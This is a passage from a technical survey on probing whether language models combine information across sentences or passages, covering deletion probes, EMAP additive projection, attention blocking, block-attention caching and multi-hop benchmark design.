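The probe can also overestimate how much a model combines facts, if the model fails because something about the shortened text misleads it. For current language models, deleting text seems to do little harm in itself. When Tao and colleagues deleted unrelated text of similar length from MuSiQue questions, 97 to 98 percent of three models' correct answers stayed correct, compared with 73 to 76 percent after deleting a supporting paragraph.

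But deleting a relevant passage changes surface features of the text in ways that deleting unrelated text does not. *ChainCheck* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that judge whether a set of passages contains enough evidence to answer a question. A simple classifier that used only features such as length and word overlap with the question identified sets lacking a supporting passage with an AUC of 0.922, where guessing gives 0.5. A model may therefore react to the lower overlap rather than to the missing link between facts.

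Han and colleagues instead broke the link between two passages by changing a name in one of them. For example, if one passage says that a reserve protects the bonobo and another gives the bonobo's former name, replacing "bonobo" with another animal in only the second passage breaks the link. The same classifier then had an AUC of only 0.568. As a control, they changed the name in both passages, which alters the text but keeps the link.

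On MuSiQue, a classifier trained on a language model's internal state separated original texts from broken ones with an AUC of 0.970. But it did no better than chance at ranking the control texts, which had been changed consistently, above the broken ones, so it had mostly learned to detect the edit. On another benchmark, the same classifier also reacted to the broken connection. A method that looks at one passage at a time can also do almost perfectly on a test meant to detect broken connections between passages. On HotpotQA, a score based only on each passage's probability under a language model, computed separately for each passage, separated original from broken texts with an AUC of 0.997.

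### Fact-checkers and large language models

In *FactCG*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) adapted the DiRe idea to models that check whether a document supports a claim. They selected supported claims that need several evidence sentences and deleted enough of those sentences that the rest no longer supported the claim. A model passes if it accepts the claim with the full document and rejects it after the deletion. This avoids part of the guessing problem because the deletion changes the correct response, whereas in question answering the same answer counts as right both times.

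The table compares the FactCG models with two earlier fact-checkers. The middle column is the share of claims that pass divided by the share of acceptances that change.

| Model | Claims that pass | Accepted with full document | Acceptances that change to rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 13.9% | 76% | 18.2% |
| MiniCheck, RoBERTa | 24.4% | 71% | 34.3% |
| FactCG, RoBERTa | 24.4% | 45% | 54.0% |
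| MiniCheck, DeBERTa | 26.5% | 70% | 37.8% |
| FactCG, DeBERTa | 33.9% | 76% | 44.8% |
| MiniCheck, Flan-T5 | 28.9% | 78% | 37.0% |
| FactCG, Flan-T5 | 32.3% | 71% | 45.5% |

Lei and colleagues conclude that their training data, which include claims built from several connected facts, lead to more connected reasoning. The DeBERTa and Flan-T5 results support this, but with RoBERTa, FactCG and MiniCheck pass on the same share of claims. FactCG has a better rate in the last column only because it accepts far fewer of the supported claims.

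In most rows, more than half of the correct acceptances remain after the deletion. The models' design may partly explain this. The FactCG models split long documents into chunks of 400 or 550 tokens, score each chunk separately and keep the highest score. They are therefore chunk-local and cannot connect evidence sentences in different chunks, regardless of training.

The deletion test of Tao and colleagues gives a rough upper limit on the share of large language models' correct HotpotQA answers that depend on combining facts, although it does not combine answers by confidence. Each question had two deletions, and a deletion broke 16.6 percent of correct answers on average, so at most about 33 percent can have failed after at least one. The rest stayed correct after both and would count as disconnected under DiRe. For XLNet in 2020, the share attributed to combining facts was 24 percent (17.5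 of 71.9 points). These figures give no sign that newer models depend much more on combining facts on HotpotQA, but the studies used different scores, and Tao and colleagues deleted only the supporting sentences, not whole paragraphs.

### Removing interactions from the outputs

Comparing an additive model with a more powerful one gives indirect evidence about interactions, because the more powerful model may do better for some other reason, such as making better use of the text alone. Hessel and Lee therefore proposed EMAP (empirical multimodally-additive function projection), which keeps the trained model and replaces its outputs with those of the closest additive model.

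Take N pairs of a text t and an image v. EMAP runs the model f on every text with every image, including mismatched pairs, which gives a table of N² outputs with a row for each text and a column for each image. The new output for pair i is the mean of its row plus the mean of its column minus the mean of the whole table:

$$\hat f(t_i,v_i)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}f(t_i,v_j)+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}f(t_j,v_i)-\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j,k}f(t_j,v_k)$$

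The row mean averages the model's output for one text over all the images, and the column mean averages its output for one image over all the texts. Both include the overall mean, so EMAP subtracts it once. In Hessel and Lee's three-pair example, the first pair has an output of −1.3, a row mean of −0.4 and a column mean of 0.2, and the overall mean is 0.6. Its new output is −0.4 + 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.8, so the model would still answer "no".

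If the model is already additive, with f(t, v) = g(t) + h(v), the averages of g and h cancel, so the output stays the same. Hessel and Lee prove that the result is otherwise the unique additive function with the smallest total squared difference from the original table.

The questions about the two doors show what this removes. Suppose a model answers both perfectly, with an output of 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no":

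| a | b | "Are both locked?" | After EMAP | "Is exactly one locked?" | After EMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 |

For "a and b", the row means are 0 and 0.5, as are the column means, and the overall mean is 0.25. The outputs change, but with a threshold of 0.5 every answer stays correct. For "exactly one", every mean is 0.5, so every new output is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 and accuracy falls to chance. An additive model can represent all of the 16 yes-or-no functions of two bits except "exactly one" and its opposite, "same". The functions it can represent become rare with more inputs. Hessel and Lee sampled more than 5 million random logical functions with three bits on each side and found none that an additive model could fit perfectly.

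How much accuracy EMAP removes also depends on how common each case is. Suppose each door is locked in only 10 percent of the texts, and the model still always answers correctly whether exactly one is locked. EMAP's outputs are now 0.02 when neither door is locked, 0.82 when one is, and 1.62 when both are. Only the last case is now wrong, and it makes up 1 percent of the texts, so accuracy falls from 100 to 99 percent. The model still computes the same function as before. A small loss after EMAP therefore shows that few answers in this dataset depend on interactions, but the model may still be able to use them.

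### What EMAP found for images and text

Hessel and Lee first checked tasks that should require interactions. On the artificial task with random vectors described earlier, EMAP reduced a neural network's accuracy from 99.0 to 53.8 percent, close to guessing. They then tested LXMERT, a transformer for images and text, on two image-question datasets whose creators had balanced them against shortcuts. The table shows these results and those for five of the seven unbalanced tasks, which use social media posts. The measures differ between tasks.

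| Task | Linear additive model | Best model with interactions | That model after EMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image questions (VQA 2.0) | – | 70.3 | 40.5 |
| Image questions (GQA) | – | 60.3 | 41.0 |
| Intent of Instagram posts | 90.4 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Relation of text and image in tweets | 51.3 | 53.4 | 51.0 |
| Popularity of Reddit posts | 63.7 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| Sentiment of tweets, small dataset | 75.6 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
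| Sentiment of tweets, larger dataset | 76.1 | 80.9 | 80.7 |

In the last row, a model with interactions beats the linear one by 4.8 points, but removing the interactions lowers its score by only 0.2 points. Most of the advantage must therefore come from something an additive model can also do, such as using the text or the image in a more complex way, rather than from combining the two. A large gap between a sentence-local and a whole-document model could likewise come mostly from more complex use of individual sentences.

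Among the social media tasks, only the one about the relation of text and image lost noticeably under EMAP, by 2.4 points. On the others, the model's answers before and after EMAP agreed in more than 95 percent of cases. Hessel and Lee caution that an EMAP result applies only to one model on one dataset. LXMERT clearly uses interactions between text and image on the balanced questions, so its design does not prevent it from learning them. The social media tasks may not need these interactions, or the models may have had too little data to learn them.

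Results for more recent models also vary by benchmark. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) analyzed 20 vision-language models on six benchmarks, measuring information that requires both text and image separately from information in the text alone. The combined part was larger on MMBench, MMStar and POPE, but the text alone accounted for more than 60 percent on MMMU, PMC-VQA and Reefknot.

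### Two meanings of combining

DiRe and EMAP can disagree because they remove different things. The additive model from earlier computes 4a + 4b − 6 and answers "Are both locked?" with "yes" if the total is positive. If a deleted sentence adds nothing to the total, the total is at most −2 and the model always answers "no". The combined answer is then wrong when both doors are locked, so 25 of the model's 100 points count as combining facts under DiRe. EMAP changes nothing when applied to the totals rather than the probabilities, because the model is additive.

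Both results are correct, since a "yes" requires both sentences but no interaction between them. A model that only adds up evidence can therefore earn the points that DiRe counts as combining facts.

### Applying EMAP to sentences

Hessel and Lee suggest using EMAP for text with two parts, such as a premise and a hypothesis. The formula extends to a document with n sentences:

$$\hat f(s_1,\ldots,s_n)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bar f_k(s_k)-(n-1)\bar f$$

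The mean for sentence k covers all recombined documents that keep this sentence in its place, and the last term uses the mean over all recombined documents. EMAP needs 250,000 model runs for 500 documents of two parts each. If each document has eight sentences instead, there are about 4 × 10²¹ combinations, so researchers would have to estimate the means from a random sample.

Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *MULTIVIZ*, also note that the averages may be impractical for more than two inputs. They instead measure how the effect of a small change in one input varies with another input, using the second derivative

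$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2}$$

The mixed second derivative is zero for an additive model. The claim that it is nonzero for any model with interactions does not hold for every network. The small "exactly one" network described earlier has interactions, but it is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero wherever it exists. Researchers can use this method on smooth networks, but in general a zero result does not rule out interactions.

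The outputs also have to mean the same thing for every recombined document. This holds for classification, where the labels stay the same, but not directly for a model that marks an answer in the text, because the model cannot mark "Porto" once the sentence containing it has been replaced. Researchers would also need alternative sentences for each question, since a sentence about Ines's folders is no use for answering when a singer was born.

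Even then, many recombined documents would make little sense. "It was established in 1991" might follow a sentence about a singer, or a text might contradict itself about where someone was born. Mismatched images and captions have the same problem, but sentences in a document depend on each other more closely, through pronouns, repeated names and the order of events. If a model gave the same output for every incoherent text, nearly all the outputs in the table would be identical, so the new outputs would be almost constant. Accuracy would then fall sharply, even if the model treated the sentences of ordinary documents additively.

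Researchers could avoid this by recombining only sentences that fit together. In the folder text, the first sentence can put the contract in the blue or the red folder, and the second can send the blue folder to Porto and the red one to Braga, or the reverse. All four combinations are natural texts, and the correct answer is Porto in two and Braga in the other two. If a model gets all four right, EMAP would change its output to 0.5 for each, so the model must have used an interaction between the sentences. To use this method on an existing benchmark, researchers would have to write such alternatives for every document.

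## Blocking attention between segments, with and without retraining

Blocking attention between segments stops one segment from affecting how the model encodes another, without changing the text as deleting or shuffling would. Researchers can block attention in a trained model at test time or train a model with the block in place from the start. In both cases, they have to make sure that information can't pass between the segments some other way.

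### Direct links and detours

A mask blocks the link between two tokens by setting their attention score to minus infinity. In the folder text, masking every pair of tokens from different sentences stops the word "folder" in the second sentence from directly receiving the information that this folder holds the contract.

The question can still provide a detour if attention runs both ways between it and each sentence. To check for detours, write A for the table of open links, with a row for each reader and a column for each source, in the order sentence one, sentence two, question. Squaring the table counts the routes through two layers:

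$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}2&1&2\\1&2&2\\2&2&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The zeros have become ones, so after two layers each sentence's encoding can depend on the other sentence, by way of the question. If the sentences cannot read the question, the zeros remain however many layers there are:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\2&2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

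The question still receives information from both sentences, so it can combine them.

Special tokens can also carry information between sentences that cannot attend to each other directly. BERT-type encoders put a classification token at the start of the input and a separator token after each part, and the model computes its answer from the classification token's final vector. If every sentence can attend to one of these tokens and that token can attend to every sentence, it connects them just as the question does.

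### How information gets around a blocked link

The most detailed studies of such routes concern cross-encoders, search models that read a query and a document together and score the document's relevance. *Understanding Matching Mechanisms in Cross-Encoders* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2025) divided the input into five parts: the classification token, the query, the document and two separators. The study then blocked each of the 25 links between these parts, including each part's link to itself. Its measure, nDCG@10, is higher when a model places relevant documents nearer the top of its first ten results.

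| Blocked link | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.81 |
| Query reads document | 0.80 |
| Document reads query | 0.79 |
| Classification token reads document | 0.81 |
| Classification token reads query | 0.79 |
| Document reads itself | 0.67 |
| Classification token reads anything | 0.48 |
| (Documents in random order) | 0.48 |

Blocking all of the classification token's sources of information reduces the ranking to chance, but blocking only its link to the query or only its link to the document lowers the score by at most 0.02. Apparently, when one link is blocked, the information can still reach the token through the other. A small drop after blocking one link is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use that link.

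One way to deal with such substitutes is to block many links at once. In *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, the same group trained masks that blocked as many links as possible while preserving the model's predictions. They also estimated how much each link contributes to the score, and blocked links from the first layer up to a chosen layer. In all three models they studied, the query and the document exchange information in the early and middle layers. The information then collects in the query's tokens and reaches the classification token mainly in the last few layers.

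The study also found that its blocking method leaked information, because it set attention weights to zero after the softmax instead of setting the scores to minus infinity before it. Suppose a token's score for itself is 1, and its score for a hidden token is 0 or 3, depending on the hidden token's content. Its weight on itself is then 0.73 or 0.12. Setting the hidden token's weight to zero afterwards doesn't change either value, so the hidden token still affects the result. If the hidden token's score were set to minus infinity before the softmax, the token's weight on itself would be 1 in both cases.

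The leak can be large. When the classification token of one model, MiniLM, could read only itself in every layer, the model kept about 80 percent of its performance. It should have done no better than a random order, because the classification token starts out the same for every document, though a random order also keeps a good part of the score on this measure. In a follow-up test on one query and an unrelated document, MiniLM rated the document more relevant the higher the researchers set the token's attention weight on itself.

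In *MICE*, Vast, Morand and colleagues (2026) avoided the leak by masking before the softmax. They trained a separate model under each mask, so no model was tested under a restriction it hadn't been trained with. The masks are cumulative, and the scores are nDCG@10 multiplied by 100 and averaged over five training runs.

| Mask | MiniLM, usual search tasks | MiniLM, other tasks | Ettin, usual search tasks | Ettin, other tasks |
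|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 44.7 | 61.0 | 48.3 |
| Classification token cannot read document | 64.0 | 50.2 | 60.9 | 48.7 |
| Document cannot read query | 63.0 | 49.0 | 60.1 | 46.7 |
| Query cannot read document in early layers | 62.6 | 47.2 | 59.9 | 42.8 |

On the usual tasks, even the strictest mask lowers scores by little more than a point. The models can learn to pass all the information about the document through the query. On other tasks, the masks improve MiniLM's scores, perhaps by preventing it from learning patterns that do not transfer. The strictest mask clearly lowers Ettin's scores on these tasks.

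All three studies concern attention between a query and a document. Blocking attention within the document comes closest to separating its sentences, but it also blocks attention between words in the same sentence. The drop to 0.67 therefore doesn't show whether attention between sentences is necessary.

### Blocking links between sentences

*ETRACER* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) blocked attention between sentences. Its model, eTracer, checks a response against its sources (the "context") by labelling each pair of a response sentence and a context sentence as support, contradiction or irrelevant. The encoder reads the whole response and all the context together, and a small network assigns each label using the vectors of two marker tokens, one after each sentence in the pair.

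The researchers blocked attention between segments in the trained model at test time. They also trained a model that processes only one pair of sentences at a time, using the same pretrained encoder, data and training objective.

| Model | Support F1 | Contradict F1 |
|---|---|---|
| eTracer, nothing blocked | 75.58 | 89.20 |
| Links between response sentences blocked | 73.78 | 85.22 |
| Links between context sentences blocked | 57.47 | 75.58 |
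| Both blocked | 60.04 | 67.56 |
| Trained on one pair at a time | 72.31 | 70.04 |

Blocking the links between context sentences lowers Support F1 by 18.11 points and Contradict F1 by 13.62, while blocking those between response sentences lowers them by only 1.80 and 3.98. Chu and colleagues infer from the first result that establishing support often requires reading several context sentences together.

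The last row casts doubt on that inference. The pair model has no access to other context sentences, yet it scores 72.31 for support, far above the blocked versions of eTracer. Blocking both kinds of link lowers eTracer's support score by 15.54 points. The unblocked eTracer scores only 3.27 points above the pair model, so the other 12.27 points of the loss probably come from imposing a restriction that eTracer was not trained with. Blocking more links also raises the support score from 57.47 to 60.04, which fits this explanation.

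For contradictions, by contrast, training without context makes up for little of the loss. eTracer loses 21.64 points when both kinds of link are blocked, and the pair model, which is trained without context, still trails the unblocked eTracer by 19.16. Over three training runs, eTracer's average lead over the pair model was 17.69 points for contradictions and 2.93 for support. This is good evidence that context helps to detect contradictions in this benchmark.

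How it helps is less certain. Chu and colleagues suggest that the model compares supporting and contradicting sentences that are worded alike. But annotators wrote nearly all the contradictions as short paragraphs, which the researchers added to the context as separate documents, so a model that sees neighboring sentences might recognize such a paragraph as a unit. Shuffling the context sentences, which breaks up these paragraphs, lowered Contradict F1 by 18.85 points and Support F1 by only 5.16.

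The few natural contradictions in the test data suggest that eTracer's advantage is not due only to the added paragraphs. The pair model identified one of the 24 contradictions, while eTracer identified 18. A version of eTracer trained without any natural contradictions also identified 18.

The blocked versions of eTracer are not sentence-local either. Each context sentence can still attend to the response, and the response can attend to every context sentence, so information can still pass between context sentences through the response. The drops therefore do not measure the effect of complete separation.

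### Separate passages in large language models

Researchers block attention in large language models mainly to save computation. Many systems search for relevant passages and put them in the prompt before the question. In a left-to-right model, a passage's keys and values depend on all the text before it, so the system has to recompute them whenever that text changes. If the model encodes each passage alone, the system can store and reuse its keys and values.

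*Block-Attention for Efficient Prefilling* (Ma, Wang and Lan, 2024) introduced this as block attention. Each passage is a block whose tokens attend only to that passage, while the final block, which contains the question, attends to the whole input. The system adjusts the stored keys to each passage's position in the new prompt. For a 32,000-token input, block attention reduces the computation needed before the first word of the answer by 99.8 percent.

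The method also tests how much a model depends on encoding passages together. Ma and colleagues retrained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general instructions and on questions that each came with ten retrieved passages. They trained it on every example twice, once with full attention and once with block attention. The table gives the percentage of outputs that contained a correct answer. 2WikiMultiHopQA, like HotpotQA, is a multi-hop benchmark.

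| Model | Attention in the test | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Full | 62.0 | 68.4 | 58.6 | 75.7 |
| Original | Block | 42.9 | 42.1 | 48.3 | 66.5 |
| Retrained with full attention only | Full | 73.2 | 74.8 | 61.5 | 75.8 |
| Retrained with both | Full | 73.6 | 75.2 | 62.2 | 76.2 |
| Retrained with both | Block | 72.2 | 72.3 | 60.4 | 75.1 |

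Without retraining, block attention lowers the average score from about 66 to 50. (Elsewhere the paper gives the drop as 67.9 to 48.0, which does not match these scores.) The loss is 19 and 26 points on the multi-hop benchmarks and about 10 on the other two. After retraining, the model does almost as well with block attention as the one trained only with full attention, even though it still encodes the passages separately. Most of these questions therefore don't require the passages to be encoded together, and the larger multi-hop losses before retraining don't show that the model had been connecting the passages as it encoded them.

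The last two rows give the cleanest comparison because they use the same weights, and the model was trained with both kinds of attention. Encoding the passages together adds 1.1 points on TriviaQA, 1.4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 1.8 on Natural Questions and 2.9 on HotpotQA. The largest gain is on a multi-hop benchmark, but the differences are small enough that another training run might change their order.

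### What a drop without retraining contains

As with shuffled text, a drop in score when attention is blocked without retraining can come from missing information or from unfamiliar input. A task that needs only one passage can help distinguish these causes. *Towards Generalization of Block Attention via Automatic Segmentation and Block Distillation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which the model gets numbered paragraphs and a summary of one of them, and has to give that paragraph's number. Each paragraph starts with its number, so the model can find the answer without connecting one paragraph to another.

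Even the block-trained model of Ma and colleagues did badly on this kind of task. On the group of synthetic tasks that includes it, the model scored 12.17 with block attention, while the original model scored 65.67 with full attention. Li and colleagues attribute this to abnormal attention at the start of each block. Language models tend to attend heavily to the first few tokens of an input, regardless of their content. If a system encodes ten passages separately, the question's tokens must attend to a context with ten such beginnings instead of one.

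Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested in *KV Packet* whether repairing the boundaries is enough. They left the language model unchanged and placed eight trained vectors before each document and eight after it. There was still no attention between documents, and the vectors were the same for every document, so they could not carry facts from one document to another. In most of their tests on two models and four datasets, including HotpotQA, F1 was close to the score with full attention and well above the score for separate encoding without the vectors. A gap remained for one model on MuSiQue. This is strong evidence that much of the drop comes from the boundaries and not from the missing attention between documents.

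A passage encoded with full attention to the others is also less useful when the model uses it alongside passages that were encoded separately. *Where Should a KV-Cache Repair Budget Go?* (2026) replaced the stored encoding of the most important passage with the one it would have had under full attention. This raised the study's measure of retained performance by 0.11 if the earlier passages kept their separate encodings, and by 0.25 if they also got their full-attention encodings.

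Missing connections may still matter more on multi-hop questions. *KVShareArena* (2026) compared repair methods on five models and measured how much of the gap between a floor and a ceiling score each method recovered. Correcting only the positions recovered 63 percent on questions about scientific papers, 55 percent on single-document questions and 21 percent on multi-hop questions. The method of Chen and colleagues recovered 79, 74 and 52 percent, respectively. Its weaker result on multi-hop questions fits the idea that these questions depend more on joint encoding, but retrained models might learn to manage without it.

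The type of task alone does not show why performance drops. In *Kamera* (2026), reusing separately encoded content halved accuracy on two image tasks, and a small correction restored it. The paper attributes the loss to missing connections between chunks. But in one of the tasks the model has to find a single image that matches the question, and some of the results are based on only 29 items.

### Training with a full-attention teacher

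Li and colleagues retrained models by block distillation, which uses a frozen copy of the original model, with full attention, as a teacher. They put four copies of a new marker token at the start of each block to make the boundaries less disruptive. During training, they isolated a random selection of blocks and taught the retrained model to match the teacher's predictions in the rest of the text, so it learned from more than the final block.

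They also gave more weight to words that are hard to predict without the other blocks. Let CE be the teacher's prediction error for a word. The weight of that word is

$$w=\alpha\max(\text{CE}_{\text{block}}-\text{CE}_{\text{full}},\,0)+\beta$$

where β is a small minimum weight. If isolating the blocks doesn't make the word harder to predict, it gets only the minimum.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on LongBench, a collection of long-input tasks, and on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations. Prompt Cache is an existing method for reusing separately encoded text without retraining.

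| Model and attention | LongBench average | LongBench, multi-document questions | LoCoMo, multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, full attention | 39.63 | 36.88 | 39.98 |
| Original, Prompt Cache | 30.12 | 28.36 | 19.78 |
| Distilled, block attention | 40.86 | 37.55 | 37.05 |
| Distilled, full attention | 41.29 | 38.74 | 38.86 |

Encoding segments separately without retraining cuts the score on LoCoMo's multi-hop questions by about half, and distillation recovers most of the loss. On LongBench, the distilled model scores higher than the original, but nearly all of that lead comes from code tasks, where the score rises from 4.89 to 11.98. Without those tasks, both models average 46.6.

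The original model also lacked the additional training, so it is fairer to compare the distilled model with itself under full attention. With full attention instead of block attention, the distilled model scores 1.19 points higher on multi-document questions and 1.81 points higher on LoCoMo's multi-hop questions. The other three models that Li and colleagues distilled also did better on both with full attention, by 0.1 to 2.0 points. Joint encoding thus seems to give a small advantage, though training choices can matter more. With block attention, weighting every word equally in training raised Qwen3-4B's score on multi-document questions from 37.55 to 42.87 but lowered its score on single-document questions from 46.17 to 39.87.

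These LongBench averages agree with the scores for the separate task types, but some others in the paper don't. For Qwen3-8B with full attention, Li and colleagues list the same task-type scores in two tables but give the average as 37.85 in one and 36.05, the correct value, in the other.

### The final segment can do the combining

The recovery after retraining shows that a model can answer most of these questions when every segment before the last is encoded independently. The model may still need to combine information across segments to do so, since the final segment attends to all the others in every layer.

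If each sentence in the text about the two folders is a separate block and the question "Where is the contract?" comes at the end, the question's vector for "contract" can attend to the first sentence in one layer and pick up "blue folder". In a later layer, it can attend to the blue folder in the second sentence and pick up "Porto". This works as long as the second sentence's encoding keeps both destinations. If the model writes out its reasoning, each new word can also attend to both sentences, which gives the model more chances to connect them.

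A model with block attention has a segment-local encoder and a powerful aggregator, so its success could involve extensive reasoning across segments. By contrast, single-paragraph BERT only compares the scores of separate paragraphs and could not have followed the folders in this way.

The recovery in performance after retraining also doesn't show how the original model worked. The original may have connected passages while encoding them, and the retrained model may have learned to connect them in the final segment instead.

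### Where the cuts fall

Ma and colleagues' experiments used passages from a search program, so the boundaries were obvious. For other texts, someone has to decide where to cut. Li and colleagues trained a segmenter to find natural boundaries and compared it with simpler rules that produced the same number of blocks. They used the earlier block-trained model, which had not been trained on the segmenter's output.

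| Where the text is cut | Multi-document questions | Single-document questions | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (original model, full attention) | 42.09 | 45.03 | 25.24 |
| At learned boundaries | 34.33 | 42.93 | 24.93 |
| At evenly spaced points | 36.05 | 40.52 | 24.75 |
| At random points | 36.96 | 40.49 | 15.30 |
| At sentence-ending punctuation | 10.76 | 13.27 | 22.24 |

Splitting the text at punctuation instead of at learned boundaries lowers the score on multi-document questions from 34.33 to 10.76, but lowers the summarization score only from 24.93 to 22.24. A researcher who tried only punctuation might conclude that multi-document questions depend heavily on joint encoding, even though the loss is much smaller with learned boundaries.

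The segmenter has the highest average over all task types, 31.83 when recalculated from the separate scores (the paper lists 32.82). Li and colleagues take this as evidence that blocks should be meaningful units. But that cannot explain why cutting at punctuation fails, because cutting at random points, even mid-sentence, works better than the segmenter on multi-document questions. Punctuation may fail because a cut after the question mark separates the question from the final block. The question's tokens could then no longer attend to the documents, and only the few words after the question could combine information from them. Summarization would suffer less, because the model can select important content without a specific question.

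## Benchmarks built so that reading in pieces fails

One paragraph is enough to answer many HotpotQA questions, so later designers tried to build benchmarks that require combining facts. Some chose harder distractors or stricter scoring. Others wrote questions and passages that are hard to interpret on their own, or made the texts very long.

### Harder distractors

Min and colleagues judged that 35 percent of the bridge questions in their sample could be answered from only one paragraph because the distractors were weak. They therefore looked for distractors that would mislead their single-paragraph BERT. For each question, they took 50 Wikipedia paragraphs that shared words with it, ran the model on each, and kept the eight that the model rated most likely to contain the answer. In a second version, they used only paragraphs about the same type of entity as the gold paragraphs, such as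 people. The table shows F1.

| Distractors in the test | Trained with original distractors | Trained with misleading distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.08 | 59.12 |
| Misleading | 46.84 | 60.10 |
| Misleading, same type of entity | 40.73 | 58.42 |

The researchers picked the distractors to fool this particular model, so its score was almost certain to fall. The 20-point drop in the first column therefore does not show that the questions now require two paragraphs. Retraining tests whether another model with the same restriction can learn to reject such distractors, and the retrained model's score of 60.10 shows that it largely can.

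A claim about the benchmark depends on the best paragraph-local score, which the new distractors lowered by at most 7 points, not 20. However, the researchers chose the test distractors to mislead the first model, so a second set chosen to mislead the retrained model might lower the score again. Measuring how far distractors can lower the score would require repeating the selection and retraining until the score stopped falling.

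### Versions with a fact missing

Trivedi and colleagues changed the scoring as well as the texts. Their starting point is that a model that never connects two facts should behave the same toward one of them whether or not the other is present. They replace each question with a group of three versions and ask the model whether each text is sufficient to answer it:

| Version | What the researchers remove | Correct verdict |
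|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first supporting fact | Insufficient |
| 2 | The second supporting fact | Insufficient |
| 3 | A random distractor | Sufficient |

Removing a distractor from the third version keeps the number of paragraphs equal, so that a model can't recognize the sufficient text by its length. The model gets credit for its answer only if all three verdicts are right:

$$\text{credit}=\mathbf{1}[\text{all three verdicts right}]\times F_1(\text{answer to version 3})$$

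A model that calls every text sufficient, or every text insufficient, gets nothing.

In the example about the Cold War and India's independence, suppose the text also says that another war started in 1950. When the Cold War fact is missing, a disconnected model may treat the other war as a substitute and classify the text as sufficient. A model that connects the facts should detect that 1950 is not the year India became independent.

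Under the DiRe probe, XLNet trained for disconnected reasoning reached 59.8 F1 on the original benchmark and 40.7 with the new scoring. The two scores measure different things because the new scoring also requires correct verdicts, and a model can lose points on those for reasons unrelated to connecting facts. Trivedi and colleagues argue that the stricter scoring does not by itself explain the drop, but a 19-point drop does not mean that 19 percent of the questions became multi-hop.

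The single-paragraph XLNet lost 23 points but still scored about 44, even though it cannot connect paragraphs. One reason may be that sufficiency requires only that both facts be present. An additive model can compute this if it can recognize each fact alone, so the test is hard for it only when another passage looks like the missing fact. Surface cues can also help, as *ChainCheck* found for texts with a deleted passage.

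The sufficiency test reduced disconnected reasoning more than an earlier set of misleading paragraphs by Jiang and Bansal. When XLNet had to give the answer and the supporting sentences, disconnected reasoning earned it 47 F1 with those paragraphs, 36 with the sufficiency test and 33 with the two combined.

### Questions assembled from connected steps

In *MuSiQue* (2022), the same four researchers controlled how the questions were built. They combined existing single-hop questions into about 25,000 questions of two to four steps, in which the answer to one step fills a gap in the next. For the folder text, the steps would be "Which folder holds the contract?" and "Where did Ines take that folder?"

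MuSiQue excludes questions in which a step is unnecessary. If a model can answer the second step with the first step's answer hidden, for example because the text mentions only one city, it does not need the first step. A single-paragraph model scored about 30 F1 points lower on MuSiQue than on earlier multi-hop benchmarks. A stricter version also includes unanswerable questions, much like the sufficiency test.

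This design helped, but current models still don't need every step to answer correctly. In Tao and colleagues' deletion test, most correct answers on MuSiQue stayed correct after a piece of evidence was removed, although fewer did than on HotpotQA. One reason may be that the models used for filtering in 2022 had memorized far fewer facts than 2026 models.

### Passages that need the rest of the document

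Search systems usually split documents into chunks and convert each chunk into a vector called an embedding. They also convert the query into an embedding and return the chunks whose embeddings are most similar to it. If the system encodes each chunk alone, the embedding of "He became emperor in 1804" contains nothing about Napoleon unless the chunk also includes the earlier sentence that names him.

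*Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025) introduced ConTEB, a benchmark that tests whether embeddings use the rest of the document. Three of its eight tasks are designed to require context. In the football and geography tasks, every query names the subject of a document, and a language model rewrote every chunk except the document's first to remove mentions of that subject. For the insurance task, the researchers wrote questions that are ambiguous without the document's structure. The other five tasks use more ordinary texts and questions where the researchers expected context to help.

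One way to include context is late chunking. The encoder processes all the chunks c₁ to c_N together, which yields a vector h_t for each token, and only then divides the text. The embedding of a chunk is the average of its own token vectors:

$$\phi_{\text{LC}}(c_i)=\frac{1}{|c_i|}\sum_{t\in c_i}h_t$$

The usual method splits a document into chunks and then encodes each one, while late chunking encodes the document before splitting it. Both average over the same tokens, but with late chunking the vector for "He" can include information from the sentence that names Napoleon.

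Late chunking works without further training, but the researchers also trained a model for it. They trained it to place each query close to the right chunk and far from two kinds of wrong ones:

$$L=\lambda L_{\text{same document}}+(1-\lambda)L_{\text{other documents}}$$

The first term keeps the chunks of a document distinguishable, and the second trains the model to add information about the document to each chunk. Training with only one of the terms gave the worst results.

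The table shows nDCG@10, multiplied by 100 and averaged over each group of tasks. The last column is a control in which each document is a single chunk, so context cannot help.

| Encoding | Three tasks built to need context | Five other tasks | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate chunks | 29.2 | 65.6 | 63.2 |
| Separate chunks, further training | 31.8 | 61.0 | 54.5 |
| Late chunking | 61.7 | 60.6 | 63.2 |
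| Late chunking, further training | 84.9 | 70.0 | 60.4 |

Late chunking raises the average over all eight tasks from 52.0 to 61.0, and training raises it to 75.6. Without training, the whole gain comes from the three tasks built to need context, while the average for the other five falls by 5 points. The most informative comparison is between the two trained models, which started from the same weights and used the same data. The one that uses context scores 53 points higher on the three tasks built to need it and 9 points higher on the other five.

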